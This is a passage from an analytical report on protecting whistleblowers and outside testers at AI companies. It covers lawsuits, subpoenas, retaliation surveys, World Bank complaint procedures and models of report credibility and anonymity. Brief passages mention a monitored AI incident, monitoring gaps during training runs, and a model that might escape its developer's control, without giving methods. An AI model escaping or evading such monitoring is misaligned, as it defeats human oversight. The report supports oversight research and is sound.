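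Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, an engineer, sued xAI in California in June 2026. Kim says he repeatedly told his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety while developing its Grok chatbot, and that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to company leaders on safety. The Star's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) adds that Kim blames his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba. According to the lawsuit, Elon Musk wanted proper safety testing and Ba ignored his instructions.

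These are one party's allegations. If they are true, a manager retaliated against Kim in defiance of the chief executive, and a promise from the top of the company would not have protected him. Unlike the OpenAI researchers' letter, a lawsuit normally lets both sides demand each other's documents and question witnesses under oath. That evidence could show whether xAI had decided to dismiss Kim before it knew about the presentation.

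### Subpoenas and petitions

Outsiders have no job to lose at the companies they criticise, but they can face legal costs. Goldman (2025) reported that Encode, a three-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law, had publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home in August 2025 with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, also received a subpoena from OpenAI.

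OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its court fight with Musk, who was trying to stop its restructuring. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, that it was reasonable to ask who was funding such groups, and that deputies often deliver subpoenas. Encode says Musk does not fund it. Kwon's reasons would easily justify a narrow request about funding, but they are a weaker justification for requesting Calvin's conversations with legislators about an AI safety law.

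Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so.

For people who report in confidence, the worrying part of the subpoena is its request for messages with former employees. A nonprofit can promise to keep a person's name secret, but a court can order it to disclose the name. Government bodies often have legal rules that protect their sources, while a private body usually has to ask a judge to narrow the subpoena, which costs money. Never recording names would reduce the danger, but it would have the usual drawbacks of anonymous reports.

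Petitions to attorneys general have gone better for the outsiders who signed them. In April 2025 a group that included several former OpenAI employees urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could block the company's restructuring, to stop it from moving control away from its nonprofit. According to Fortune, five of the signatories had also joined a brief in Musk's case less than two weeks before. OpenAI said that any new structure would strengthen the nonprofit. In May, after talks with both offices, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and in October it signed the agreements that gave its safety committee firmer powers.

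### Account bans and a safe harbour for testers

Independent testers depend on companies for access to their models, and a company can end that access without going to court. In late 2023 Reid Southen, a film concept artist, showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of film stills. He says the company banned his accounts more than once during his tests. Midjourney's terms forbade copyright infringement, and to the company, a test for copied images looks much like an attempt to copy them.

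Testers may also face legal accusations. In February 2024 OpenAI told a court that The New York Times had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products to make ChatGPT reproduce articles. The newspaper, which was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, said it had only used the product to look for evidence. A graduate student without a newspaper's legal budget may stop testing after receiving a similar accusation.

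In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues proposed legal and technical protections for researchers who test AI models. Under the legal protection, a company promises not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. The technical protection covers researchers' accounts. Independent reviewers, perhaps at universities, could approve researchers in advance, or the company could give anyone it suspends a fair and transparent appeal. Longpre and colleagues argue that with the legal promise alone, a company could still stop unwelcome research by closing the researcher's account.

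Companies have a serious objection to this, because someone who asks a model for help with a biological weapon may be a tester or a terrorist, and closing the account is the quickest way to stop a terrorist. Several companies already promise not to sue people who report security flaws in good faith, but a flaw in a website is easier to define than a harmful answer from a chatbot. Approval in advance would solve most of this problem, but a company that controlled the approvals could turn away its critics, so the proposal brings in independent reviewers.

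Longpre and colleagues took the idea further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which recommended standard forms for reporting flaws in AI models and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company whose models might share the flaw. The centre could not impose sanctions, but it could give testers some protection, because a company that received a report along with its competitors would find it harder to treat the tester as a lone troublemaker.

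Unless the law changes, these protections depend on promises the companies can withdraw. They also wouldn't have helped Calvin, who was campaigning rather than testing models, or Greenblatt, who had been reading OpenAI's logs at METR's request when OpenAI's investigators came to suspect him. METR has since hired Greenblatt, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so the suspicion doesn't seem to have ended his career or METR's access.

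### Fear among colleagues, and cases that stay private

Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and none of them has confirmed it by name, though people who were afraid would be unlikely to do so. Employees who have heard only that three people broke unspecified rules can't tell which conversations with outsiders are safe. The phone checks give them another reason for caution, because an investigation into something else could uncover anything they had sent to an evaluator or a lawyer from their own phones.

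Some people have avoided the risk of dismissal by resigning before they spoke up. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 150 million views, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Two days later, two more researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind spoke out. But people who leave no longer see what the company is doing, so an oversight body that hears mainly from them will often have outdated information.

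An employee cannot estimate the likelihood of retaliation from these cases. That would require knowing how many people raised concerns and what happened to all of them, including those whom managers thanked and those who quietly lost a promotion. Newspapers mostly report dramatic dismissals, which makes retaliation look more common than it is, but they also miss most of the smaller penalties, which has the opposite effect.

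The best example of missing information comes from the Hugging Face incident. Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House Democrats' October letter, which cites The New York Times. Executives answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. When Rep. Greg Casar first asked OpenAI about the incident in August, the company referred him to its own reports and to the work of METR and Redwood, according to a follow-up letter from his office. The lawmakers say OpenAI's reply did not mention the two warnings.

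On the day of the October letter, OpenAI said that it had replayed the incident with its new monitors and that they had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Catching a known attack is easier than catching a new one, but the result suggests that the two employees' complaint had merit. Coverage of the case has not named them or reported how OpenAI treated them after they complained.

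## How the risk of retaliation is measured and assessed

The OpenAI dismissals show that speaking up can go badly, but not how often. Surveys give a better idea of the frequency because they also include people whose managers thanked them or did nothing.

### What employees say in surveys

The broadest figures come from *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2023), which covers 75,495 employees in 42 countries. In the median country, 65% of employees had seen misconduct at work in the past year, and 72% of them had reported it. Of those who reported it, 46% said they had suffered retaliation.

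Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate that about 21 in every 100 employees suffer retaliation in a single year, although the true figure could differ because each median may come from a different country. Companies don't dismiss or demote a fifth of their staff for reporting misconduct, so most of these employees must have counted something milder as retaliation, perhaps a worse shift, a cold manager or a missed invitation.

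Self-reports can overstate or understate retaliation. An employee who gets a poor review after complaining may blame the complaint when her work was the reason, while another may never learn that a manager kept her off a project for complaining. The survey also missed some of the worst cases, because people who had lost their jobs for reporting and not found another did not meet its requirement of working at least 20 hours a week for one employer.

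In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, only 16% of employees said they had faced retaliation or seen someone else suffer for reporting, compared with four in 10 board members. The employee figure is well below the 46%, even though EY counted witnesses as well as victims, probably because the samples differ. The 46% is a share of people who had reported misconduct, while EY's 16% appears to be a share of employees in general, many of whom had nothing to report. If so, EY's figure isn't far from the rough 21% above. The board members' figure may be higher because they hear about more cases than most employees do, and several of them can witness the same one.

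Comparisons over time are also difficult. In the United States, 44% of people who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 22% in 2013, according to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). Managers may have retaliated more often, or employees may have become quicker to call something retaliation. The organisation has since changed its questions about retaliation, so it offers no global trend from before 2020.

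Other surveys measure fear of retaliation. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Speak-Up Culture* reports that just over half of employees worldwide think they can question management's decisions without retaliation. The rest include neutral respondents as well as those who expect retaliation, so they can't all be counted as afraid. But this question is closer to the AI researcher's situation than the one about misconduct, because she wants to challenge a decision that may be legal.

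Fear of retaliation and actual retaliation can have different causes. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. It found that the factors studied were more closely related to people's intention to report than to whether they actually reported. It also concluded that the best predictors of retaliation were probably features of the person's situation, such as support from supervisors. This is useful to an oversight body because asking about a reporter's manager is easier than judging the reporter's character. However, correlations don't show how common retaliation is, and the samples are all more than 20 years old.

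### Surveys of AI workers

The figures on AI companies mostly measure how often workers keep quiet about concerns. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% losing equity.

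The 82% figure is less alarming given how broad the question was. It covered worries about capability and accuracy as well as safety, and staying silent in one meeting over a whole career was enough to be included. An engineer who let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count. The figure also doesn't show whether people who stayed silent would have faced retaliation for speaking up. Their reasons for staying silent are more informative because they help show which protections would work. Hiding a reporter's name addresses both the fear of losing her current job and the fear of being blacklisted, while promising to help her keep that job does little about blacklisting.

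AIWI has designed a survey with Coventry University for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The questions cover what concerns employees could raise, what stops them, which channels they know and how their companies evaluate concerns. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer's name. AIWI says it will publish a report and does not intend to rank companies.

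Like anyone who accepts anonymous reports, AIWI has to tell real laboratory staff from impostors without learning who they are. It plans to recruit through trusted routes and include trivial questions that only insiders could answer. It also says it will monitor metadata about how people complete the survey, although it promises "no metadata collection" on the same page. AIWI may mean only that it collects nothing that identifies a person, but a nervous employee would want it to say so explicitly.

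Even a well-run survey of this kind would probably not produce a reliable rate of retaliation. People with a bad experience have more reason to spend 15 minutes on it, but fear of their employer could keep others from responding, and nobody knows which group is larger.

### Whether reporting outside the company is more dangerous

The retaliation cases that AIWI cites can't show whether reporting internally or externally is riskier, because most people report internally first. Dworkin and Baucus, in *Internal vs. External Whistleblowers* (1998), studied 33 people whose employers had wrongfully dismissed them for reporting, and found more extensive retaliation against those who had reported externally. Since all 33 had lost their jobs, the study can't show which route makes dismissal more likely.

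It also found that the external reporters had stronger evidence and had spent less time at the company. Either could explain some of the harsher treatment, because a manager has more to fear from an employee with proof and may feel less loyalty to a newer one. People also tend to report externally when the problem is serious and an internal report has failed, so their relationship with the employer may already be hostile by then.

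This kind of selection can create a large difference on its own. Suppose companies retaliate against 10% of people who report minor problems and 40% of people who report serious ones, whichever route they use. If four-fifths of internal reports are about minor problems and four-fifths of external reports are about serious ones, 16% of internal reporters and 34% of external reporters suffer retaliation. External reporting looks about twice as dangerous, although the choice of route makes no difference in this invented case.

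The reporting route probably does affect the risk of retaliation. An outside report can lose a company money, damage its reputation or lead to a lawsuit, and managers may see it as a betrayal even when it does no harm. To measure how much the route matters, researchers would have to compare people who used different routes but had equally serious concerns, equally good evidence and the same history inside the company. None of the figures above comes from such a comparison. They also don't distinguish a report to a prosecutor from a conversation with an evaluator who works in the same building, so nobody can yet say whether the risk of talking to an embedded evaluator is closer to that of using the company hotline or going to a newspaper.

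### How two complaint bodies assess the risk

An oversight body has to judge the danger to anyone who asks to talk to it, even before better statistics are available. Two bodies in the World Bank Group have written procedures for doing this. The World Bank set up its Inspection Panel in 1993 to hear people who believe a project it funds has harmed or will harm them. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) hears complaints about projects backed by the group's two private-sector arms, IFC, which invests in companies, and MIGA, which insures investments. The Panel and the CAO are both reporting-only bodies, and many of the people who complain to them face much worse than losing a job.

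The Inspection Panel published its retaliation guidelines in March 2016. They cover how to identify and monitor the risks to complainants and their representatives, plan ways to reduce those risks, and choose a response if retaliation happens anyway. CAO released a draft of its approach the same spring and a final version in April 2018, after consulting about 20 campaign groups, UN human rights bodies and academics. CAO's *Approach to Reprisals* says that a Human Rights Watch report on retaliation around World Bank projects helped prompt the work.

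CAO encourages people to discuss the risk of retaliation before they file a complaint, and offers encrypted apps such as Signal for these conversations. It then reassesses the risk throughout the case, according to CAO's *Addressing Concerns of Reprisals*. This matters because the risk changes as the case proceeds. For an AI researcher, it would rise when the evaluator asks for particular files, when the company reads a draft to redact it, and again on publication.

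CAO's list of harms includes damage to a person's job, future prospects or reputation, violence against their family, and imprisonment. The assessor also has to consider who has power over the person and whether anyone there has been punished for speaking up before. Front Line Defenders, one of the groups CAO consulted, teaches activists a rule of thumb that risk equals threats times vulnerabilities, divided by capacities. A threat might be a manager looking for the source of a leak, and a vulnerability might be a visa that depends on the job. Capacities include savings, a lawyer and colleagues who will back the person up. The formula has no units, so it is useful as a reminder to ask about all three rather than as a way to calculate risk.

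Some of the risk of retaliation comes from the setting in which a person raises a concern. *What does it mean for the World Bank to take a stand*, a critique by the Bank Information Center, a campaign group, argued that the Bank needed to screen projects for the risk of retaliation as it did for other risks. An evaluator could do the same before arriving at an AI company by asking how the company has treated earlier critics and what terms its contracts set for talking to outsiders.

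The assessor must also consider the risk to people who never complained. The Inspection Panel has described alleged retaliation against people presumed to have a connection with a case, including interpreters and facilitators. At an AI company, the equivalent might be a colleague presumed to be involved because they sit with the evaluator at lunch.

CAO plans preventive measures and possible responses with the person at risk, and with that person's consent. This is partly a matter of respect, but the person also knows things the assessor doesn't, such as which manager holds grudges. Consent is most important when the body has to decide whether to make the person's name public, because that can't be undone. Some people are safer if nobody knows they complained, but others are safer if everybody knows, because punishing them would then look bad.

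On request, CAO keeps identities confidential, along with any information that could indirectly put someone at risk. For an AI evaluator, that would mean removing dates, file names and distinctive phrasing as well as the evaluator's name. Inspection Panel staff may also suspend contact with complainants, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *World Bank accountability mechanisms look to improve complainant protection*. That may be right when a visit would draw attention to someone, but a frightened complainant who hears nothing for weeks could easily think the body has abandoned them. It helps if the body agrees on the silence with the complainant in advance and is honest from the start about what it can't do.

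CAO says that when retaliation happens, it gives priority to the wishes of the person at risk. It also works with IFC, MIGA and their boards, which have some influence over the company running the project because it wants their money or insurance. The Inspection Panel can also take a case to the Bank's management and board.

An embedded evaluator has no lender to back it up. If OpenAI punished someone for talking to Transluce, Transluce could complain to the board's Safety and Security Committee. If Anthropic did the same to someone who talked to METR, METR could publish a criticism. Both responses would be stronger if the contract specified that retaliation would end the assessment or appear in the final report. Such a term would discourage the company from retaliating, but it would also give the evaluator a reason to overlook retaliation, since the evaluator wants to finish its work.

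### Public naming by the United Nations

Since 2010, the UN Secretary-General has published a yearly report on retaliation against people who cooperate with the UN on human rights. The report names countries, describes individual cases and summarises any reply from the government concerned. Later editions return to earlier cases, which keeps those cases in public view beyond the first year.

The UN leaves cases out of its report on reprisals, or removes names, when publication would put someone in more danger. This is the right policy, but it means readers can't use the report to rank countries by how badly they behave. A government that frightens people into silence may appear less often than one whose activists feel able to contact the UN. The report carries no penalty, and a government can deny everything in it.

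Protecting people would be even harder in a similar report on AI companies. There are so few large developers that a line such as "one complaint of retaliation, from a monitoring team" might identify the person to their colleagues. An evaluator could group several companies together, but then the report would no longer name individual companies. Public naming would work better for someone the company has already dismissed, who has less to hide and may want the publicity.

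### Six people who know one fact

The following example uses invented numbers and ratings to show how an assessor might reason. Suppose the monitoring on a training run was switched off for a weekend, and six people know about it. One of them, a researcher, tells an evaluator. The evaluator publishes a finding that the run had gaps in its monitoring, and a manager wants to know who told the evaluator.

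In a simple example, one of six employees reports a concern to an oversight body, and her manager tries to guess who it was. With no other clues, the manager has a one-in-six chance of picking her. The body then publishes a finding that mentions a detail found in only one file. According to the company's access logs, only she and one of the other five opened that file, so the chance rises to one in two.

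If she had complained about the monitoring in meetings, the manager would suspect her more than the other five. He might consider her five times as likely as any one of them to have made the report.

| What the manager knows | Suspects | Chance of picking her, no other clues | Chance if she had complained before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run had gaps in its monitoring | 6 | 17% | 50% |
| Only two people opened the file | 2 | 50% | 83% |

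To estimate the risk of retaliation from the risk of identification, the assessor also needs the chance that the company punishes the person it picks. If that chance is 30%, the reporter's overall risk is 5% in the safest case and 25% in the most dangerous one. Real managers may not fit this calculation. One might do nothing at 17% certainty but act at 50%, in which case the log search determines whether the manager acts. Another might punish both suspects.

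The evaluator controls some of this risk. If it had left out the detail from the file, all six people would have remained under suspicion. It could also conceal the source by questioning many people at random, a method that has its own theory. Both approaches protect the researcher but take more time or make the finding less convincing.

A search of the logs can also give the wrong result. If the researcher learned about the weekend from a colleague and never opened the file, the search will rule her out and leave two innocent people as suspects.

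Now suppose that the two people in the logs are the researcher, who has unvested equity, and a contractor on a work visa. An outside researcher, who has noticed signs of the problem in the released model, separately publishes his concerns under his own name. An assessor might rate the three like this:

| Person | Likelihood of retaliation | Severity | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with unvested equity | Medium | High | She is one of two suspects, and dismissal would cost her the shares she has not yet earned |
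| Contractor on a visa | High | Very high | The company can end the contract without explanation, and the contractor may have to leave the country |
| Outside researcher | Medium | Medium | The company knows his name and can close his account, but it can't dismiss him |

The severity of retaliation for an employee depends on how much equity is at stake. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Employees usually lose unvested shares when their job ends, even without a special clause, and the company doesn't need to mention that they reported a concern.

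The contractor has less time to recover, because many people on US work visas have at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change their status or leave. The pending federal bill would cover contractors, as The Legal 500 notes, but a lawsuit takes far longer than 60 days. Retaliation against the contractor is also more likely, because ending a contract attracts less notice than dismissing a well-known researcher.

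The outside researcher keeps his salary, but the severity might be high for him too if his whole project depends on the company's models. The rating would also change if someone inside had told him about the weekend. The greatest danger would then be to his source, because the company would start looking for that person.

The contractor is in the most danger of the three, despite not having reported anything. The evaluator can ask the researcher whether she accepts the risk of publication, but it can't ask the contractor without revealing that someone talked. A procedure based only on the reporter's consent would therefore not account for the risk to the contractor. The evaluator has to consider the contractor's interests itself, and they may justify leaving the detail out even if the researcher wants it included.

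The researcher should hear the likelihood and the severity of retaliation separately and decide for herself how to weigh them. Turning the ratings into scores and multiplying them would be a mistake, because "high" is not twice "medium", and a 5% risk of having to leave the country may matter more to one person than a 50% risk of losing a research account does to another.

### Whether such ratings predict anything

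No published study appears to have tested whether people the Inspection Panel or CAO rated as high-risk later suffered more retaliation than those rated as low-risk. An external consultant reviewed CAO's approach in 2024, and CAO says it then improved how its staff assess risk. As CAO describes it, the review examined how the procedures had developed and good practice elsewhere, but did not compare risk ratings with later retaliation.

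CAO reports that 47% of its cases from 2018 to 2023 raised concerns about threats or retaliation. This figure is not comparable to the 46% in the global employee survey, because CAO counted cases in which someone was worried about retaliation, while the survey counted people who said they had experienced it.

Ratings of retaliation risk could in principle be tested against what later happens, as researchers have done with danger ratings for victims of domestic violence. An oversight body would have to record each rating before acting on it, then find out what happened to everyone, including people who decided not to report. If the true rates of retaliation were 20% for people rated low and 40% for people rated high, a study would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A single AI evaluator is unlikely to see that many people even over several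 years, so several evaluators would have to pool their records, which a company's lawyers might subpoena.

Successful protection could also make accurate risk ratings look useless. If an evaluator protects its high-risk sources most carefully and succeeds, they may suffer no more retaliation than anyone else. Some high-risk people will also withdraw before anything can happen to them. To separate these effects, researchers would need to know what protection each person received.

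For now, the ratings are structured judgement. They still have some value, because an assessor who has to fill in a row for contractors is less likely to overlook them. But an evaluator that tells a source her risk is "low" should explain that this is an opinion, not a measured rate.

To learn whether its judgements about risk were right, Apollo would also have to stay in touch with its sources for at least a year after they spoke. Earlier research by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative found that the first acts of retaliation came within three weeks of a report and that more usually followed over the next 12 months or longer. Apollo's team will be at OpenAI for four months, so most of the follow-up would take place after the team had left.

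## How the number of reports changes their credibility: the theory

If an oversight body protects the people who talk to it, more people should come forward. Some of them will be wrong about the danger, and a small staff can't look into every report. Whether protection uncovers more hazards therefore depends on how often the extra reporters are right as well as on how many there are.

### The value of one report

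The credibility of a report is the probability that the hazard is real, given that someone reported it. Suppose there are *N* projects and a share *h* of them have a hazard. If someone reports a hazardous project with probability *r*, the body will receive about *N* × *h* × *r* true reports. If someone reports a safe project with probability *f*, it will also receive about *N* × (1 − *h*) × *f* false ones. Dividing the true reports by all the reports removes *N* and leaves Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

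credibility = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

"False" means only that the project had no hazard, and the reporter may be entirely honest.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 projects are hazardous. Employees fear retaliation, so the body receives reports on only 20% of the hazardous projects and 1% of the safe ones. It gets 20 true reports and 9 false ones, so a report has a 69% chance of being true. If protection from retaliation then improves and the rates rise to 60% and 6%, the body gets 60 true reports and 54 false ones, and a report's credibility falls to 53%.

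Suppose the body can investigate 40 reports a year and always reaches the right answer. Before the change, it could investigate all 29 reports and confirm 20 hazards. Now it receives more reports than it can investigate, and 40 picked at random include about 21 true ones. It therefore confirms only about one more hazard than before, although three times as many were reported. About 39 other people took a risk to report a real hazard, and their reports were never investigated.

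Credibility fell because the ratio of *r* to *f* fell from 20 to 10, not because the number of reports changed. For a given share of hazardous projects, credibility depends only on that ratio. The table shows what would have happened if protection had changed false reports by a different amount.

| Hazardous projects reported | Safe projects reported | Total reports | Credibility | Hazards found in 40 investigations |
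|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 29 | 69% | 20 |
| 60% | 2% | 78 | 77% | 31 |
| 60% | 3% | 87 | 69% | 28 |
| 60% | 6% | 114 | 53% | 21 |
| 60% | 8% | 132 | 45% | 18 |

Protection could plausibly lead to any of the outcomes in these rows. It makes reporting easier for people with weak evidence or a grudge, which lowers the credibility of reports. But retaliation may mainly silence people with proof, in which case protection would raise it. Only experiments and the records of real complaint bodies can show which effect is larger.

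Banks have to tell the authorities about transactions that look like money laundering, and they face fines if they don't. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, showed that excessive fines push banks to report weaker and weaker suspicions, so more reports can carry less information. However, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections and found that inspections led to more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. An AI company that disciplined staff for failing to raise concerns might well get many weak reports, as Takáts describes. A promise of confidentiality doesn't put staff under that pressure to report suspicions they don't really hold.

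### Sorting, corroboration and staff

The body in the example did badly because it picked reports at random. Suppose its staff first read each report, ask a few questions, and keep 80% of the true reports and 30% of the false ones. About 64 reports remain, three-quarters of them true, and 40 investigations now find 30 hazards instead of 21. However, the staff wrongly discard 12 true reports, and sorting works less well on unsigned letters.

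Suppose two people know about each project, and each independently reports at the higher rates of 60% for hazardous projects and 6% for safe ones. Both will report 36 of the hazardous projects but only about 3 of the 900 safe ones. The body can investigate all 39 of these cases, and 92% of them are hazardous. At the old rates of 20% and 1%, it would have had only four such cases. Protection therefore helps a body much more if it looks for matching reports than if it treats each report separately.

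The calculation depends heavily on the reports being independent. If half of the people who make a false report repeat it to a colleague who then reports it too, there will be 27 false pairs instead of 3, and only 57% of the pairs will be real. Openly collected signatures have the same weakness. Nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed the July petition for pacing, which shows how many were willing to support it in front of colleagues, but they did not each examine the evidence separately.

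True reports may also lack support. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, modelled hospital staff in Britain's National Health Service who privately believe a colleague's report but keep quiet because giving evidence would expose their own conduct to scrutiny. In the model, protecting the original reporter can increase the number of reports without changing how many of them managers accept. AI teams could easily behave the same way. The engineers best placed to confirm a gap in the monitoring probably built the monitoring, or noticed the gap earlier and said nothing. If only 20% of them back up a true report instead of 60%, the 36 real pairs in the example fall to 12. Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who testify, borrowed from the leniency that competition authorities offer cartel members. A reporting-only body can't grant an amnesty, but it could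 ask the company for one before the work begins.

The simplest remedy is more staff. A body that could investigate all 114 reports would find all 60 hazards, at nearly three times the cost. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), which draws on whistleblower cases from 15 industries, recommends adequate staff and funding. But protection and staff each achieve little without the other. Before protection improved, the body could already handle all 29 reports, so extra investigators would have had nothing to do.

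### How an inquiry exposes the reporter

An inquiry can reveal that an employee reported misconduct even if nobody leaks her name. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this as a game between a body that wants to intervene against misconduct, a manager who may be misbehaving, and an employee who can see what he does. The manager can't read what the employee tells the body, but he can see whether it intervenes, and he can threaten to punish her if it does. If the body acts only on reports, he loses very little by making this threat, because he will never have to punish an employee who kept quiet. A body that responds too readily to reports therefore stops receiving them.

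The body can weaken the threat by also opening some inquiries at random. Suppose the manager thinks that only one employee could have reported him, and that there is a 10% chance this employee did. If the body opens inquiries only after reports, an inquiry raises his estimate to 100%. Suppose instead that the body also opens an inquiry in 30% of the cases where it has received no report. Out of 100 cases, 10 inquiries follow a report and 27 do not, so an inquiry raises his estimate only to 10 in 37, or about 27%.

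If the manager punishes the employee after every inquiry, he will punish 27 people who said nothing for every 10 who reported. He will lose useful staff, and employees will gain less by giving in to his threat because silence will be less safe. It is also very unfair to the 27. Random inquiries work by spreading suspicion over people who did nothing, and they protect everyone only if the manager decides that punishing on a 27% suspicion isn't worth it.

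Reports also use up investigations. The body with 40 investigations and 29 reports has only 11 left for random inquiries, so a company that sees an inquiry can still be 73% sure that a report prompted it. The body could reduce this to 36% by investigating only half the reports and using its remaining investigations for random inquiries, but it would then find about 12 hazards instead of 21. It would also have to deliberately leave some true reports uninvestigated, which would be hard to defend if one of them described a model that might escape its developer's control.

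Richter and Kusner (2026) studied this trade-off with AI audits in mind in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*. In their setting, an auditor repeatedly chooses which company or team to audit, and the company sees every choice. They require that any method of detecting a given report from those choices have a detection rate at most δ above its false alarm rate. If δ is 10 percentage points, seeing the choices improves the company's chance of correctly guessing whether someone filed the report by at most 5 points.

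They prove that simple random selection meets this standard only when it is almost useless. An auditor who sometimes picks at random and otherwise picks the most-reported team cannot beat purely random choice by more than δ. With ten teams and the same δ, the auditor would choose the most-reported team at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Their alternative is to add random noise to each team's running count of reports, audit the team with the highest noisy count, and then restart that team's count. The noise hides the effect of any single report, but a team with a large lead is still likely to be audited. In simulations, this method performed much closer to an auditor who ignores privacy than simple random selection did.

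The lead has to be very large by the standards of an AI laboratory. For a single choice between two teams with δ at 10 points, Richter and Kusner's formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about four reports, and one team must lead the other by about nine reports before the auditor picks it 95% of the time. A lead of nine is impossible if only six people know about a hazard. The method suits a regulator that collects many reports about large units, not an evaluator who hears from one researcher. Richter and Kusner also did not test it on real audit data, because they had none. They warn that it gives no protection against leaked access logs or audits with a very narrow scope, two of the likelier ways for an AI company to identify a source.

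Embedded evaluators can hide the fact that someone reported a concern more easily if they already inspect everything regularly. If METR's staff check Anthropic's monitoring every month, a question about the monitoring doesn't suggest that anyone complained. Routine conversations with employees can provide the same protection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses having employees visit a building that the verifier has secured. Sending everyone is impractical for a supplier with 100,000 employees, and limiting the visits to the most relevant staff could leave out some who know something. Sending everyone would be quite feasible for a monitoring team of 20.

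### Holding reports until they match

Many people would support a complaint but don't want to make the first one. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed letting them deposit a complaint with a trusted intermediary, who forwards it only after a set number of people have complained about the same person. Their main example was sexual harassment at universities, though they also suggested using escrows for whistleblowing. A depositor doesn't know whether she is first, but she knows she won't be alone if her complaint goes forward. Later complaints are also unlikely to be copies, because depositors can't see earlier ones.

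Some people who would have complained openly will instead deposit their complaint in an escrow, where it may never be matched. Ayres and Unkovic simulated this using guesses they had collected informally from professors and students. The escrow raised the chance that a harassing professor would face an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%, but lowered it by a twentieth for professors who had harassed only one student. About 74% of the deposited complaints were never matched. To limit the harm, Ayres and Unkovic would let people stop waiting and complain directly at any time.

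The chance of a match depends on how many people know about the AI hazard. If six people know and each has a 20% chance of depositing a report, one person's report has a 67% chance of a match from the other five. If only one other person knows, the chance is 20%. The training run may also end before a match arrives.

Matching reports would also be harder for AI safety concerns than for harassment. Two harassment complaints name the same person, but one engineer may report that a monitor was off and another that some logs are missing, and the intermediary would need technical knowledge to see that both describe the same incident. Ayres and Unkovic also foresaw that if one complaint is much more serious than the other, forwarding them together leaves the person who made the serious one almost as exposed as if she had complained alone.

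Lee and Suen (2020), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, object that two reports from an escrow are less credible than two made openly. They assume that people who commit sexual offences tend to repeat them, so a real victim has more reason than a false accuser to expect that someone else can back her up. She is more willing to speak first because she expects her report to encourage others, while a false accuser tends to wait and join in later. Willingness to go first is therefore a sign of honesty. An escrow removes that sign because, as Lee said in the American Economic Association's *Breaking the silence* (2020), "once you seal an allegation, you kill the encouragement effect."

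Their assumption seems reasonable for the researcher who found gaps in the monitoring, since her colleagues can see the same logs. But the objection applies to any confidential channel, because colleagues who don't know that she reported can't be encouraged by it. The body could restore some of that encouragement by announcing that it had received a concern about monitoring and inviting others to come forward. However, her manager would then learn that someone had reported, and the announcement could prompt others to copy her report.

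An escrow therefore makes the most sense when several people know about a hazard but none will report it first. An escrow can only delay a researcher who would have gone to an evaluator anyway.

### When publication is the only power

An oversight body's weak powers may make the reports it receives more informative. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models an offender who faces severe punishment and so avoids harming many people, since several complaints would convict him. A real victim then has less reason to expect support from other victims and may keep quiet, and reports become almost worthless as evidence. Pei and Strulovici suggest reducing the punishment as one remedy. This strengthens the case for bodies that cannot impose sanctions only if people at AI companies create hazards as deliberately as the offender in the model. A gap in monitoring is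 more likely to come from haste. A damaging publication might also be a severe punishment for a company about to sell shares, even without sanctions.

None of these models covers a body that can only publish, but similar reasoning shows that its standing depends on its record, because employees, the public and the company all have to judge it by that. Employees look at whether earlier reports had any effect and whether the people who made them stayed safe. The public looks at whether earlier findings were right, and the company looks at what happened the last time someone ignored one.

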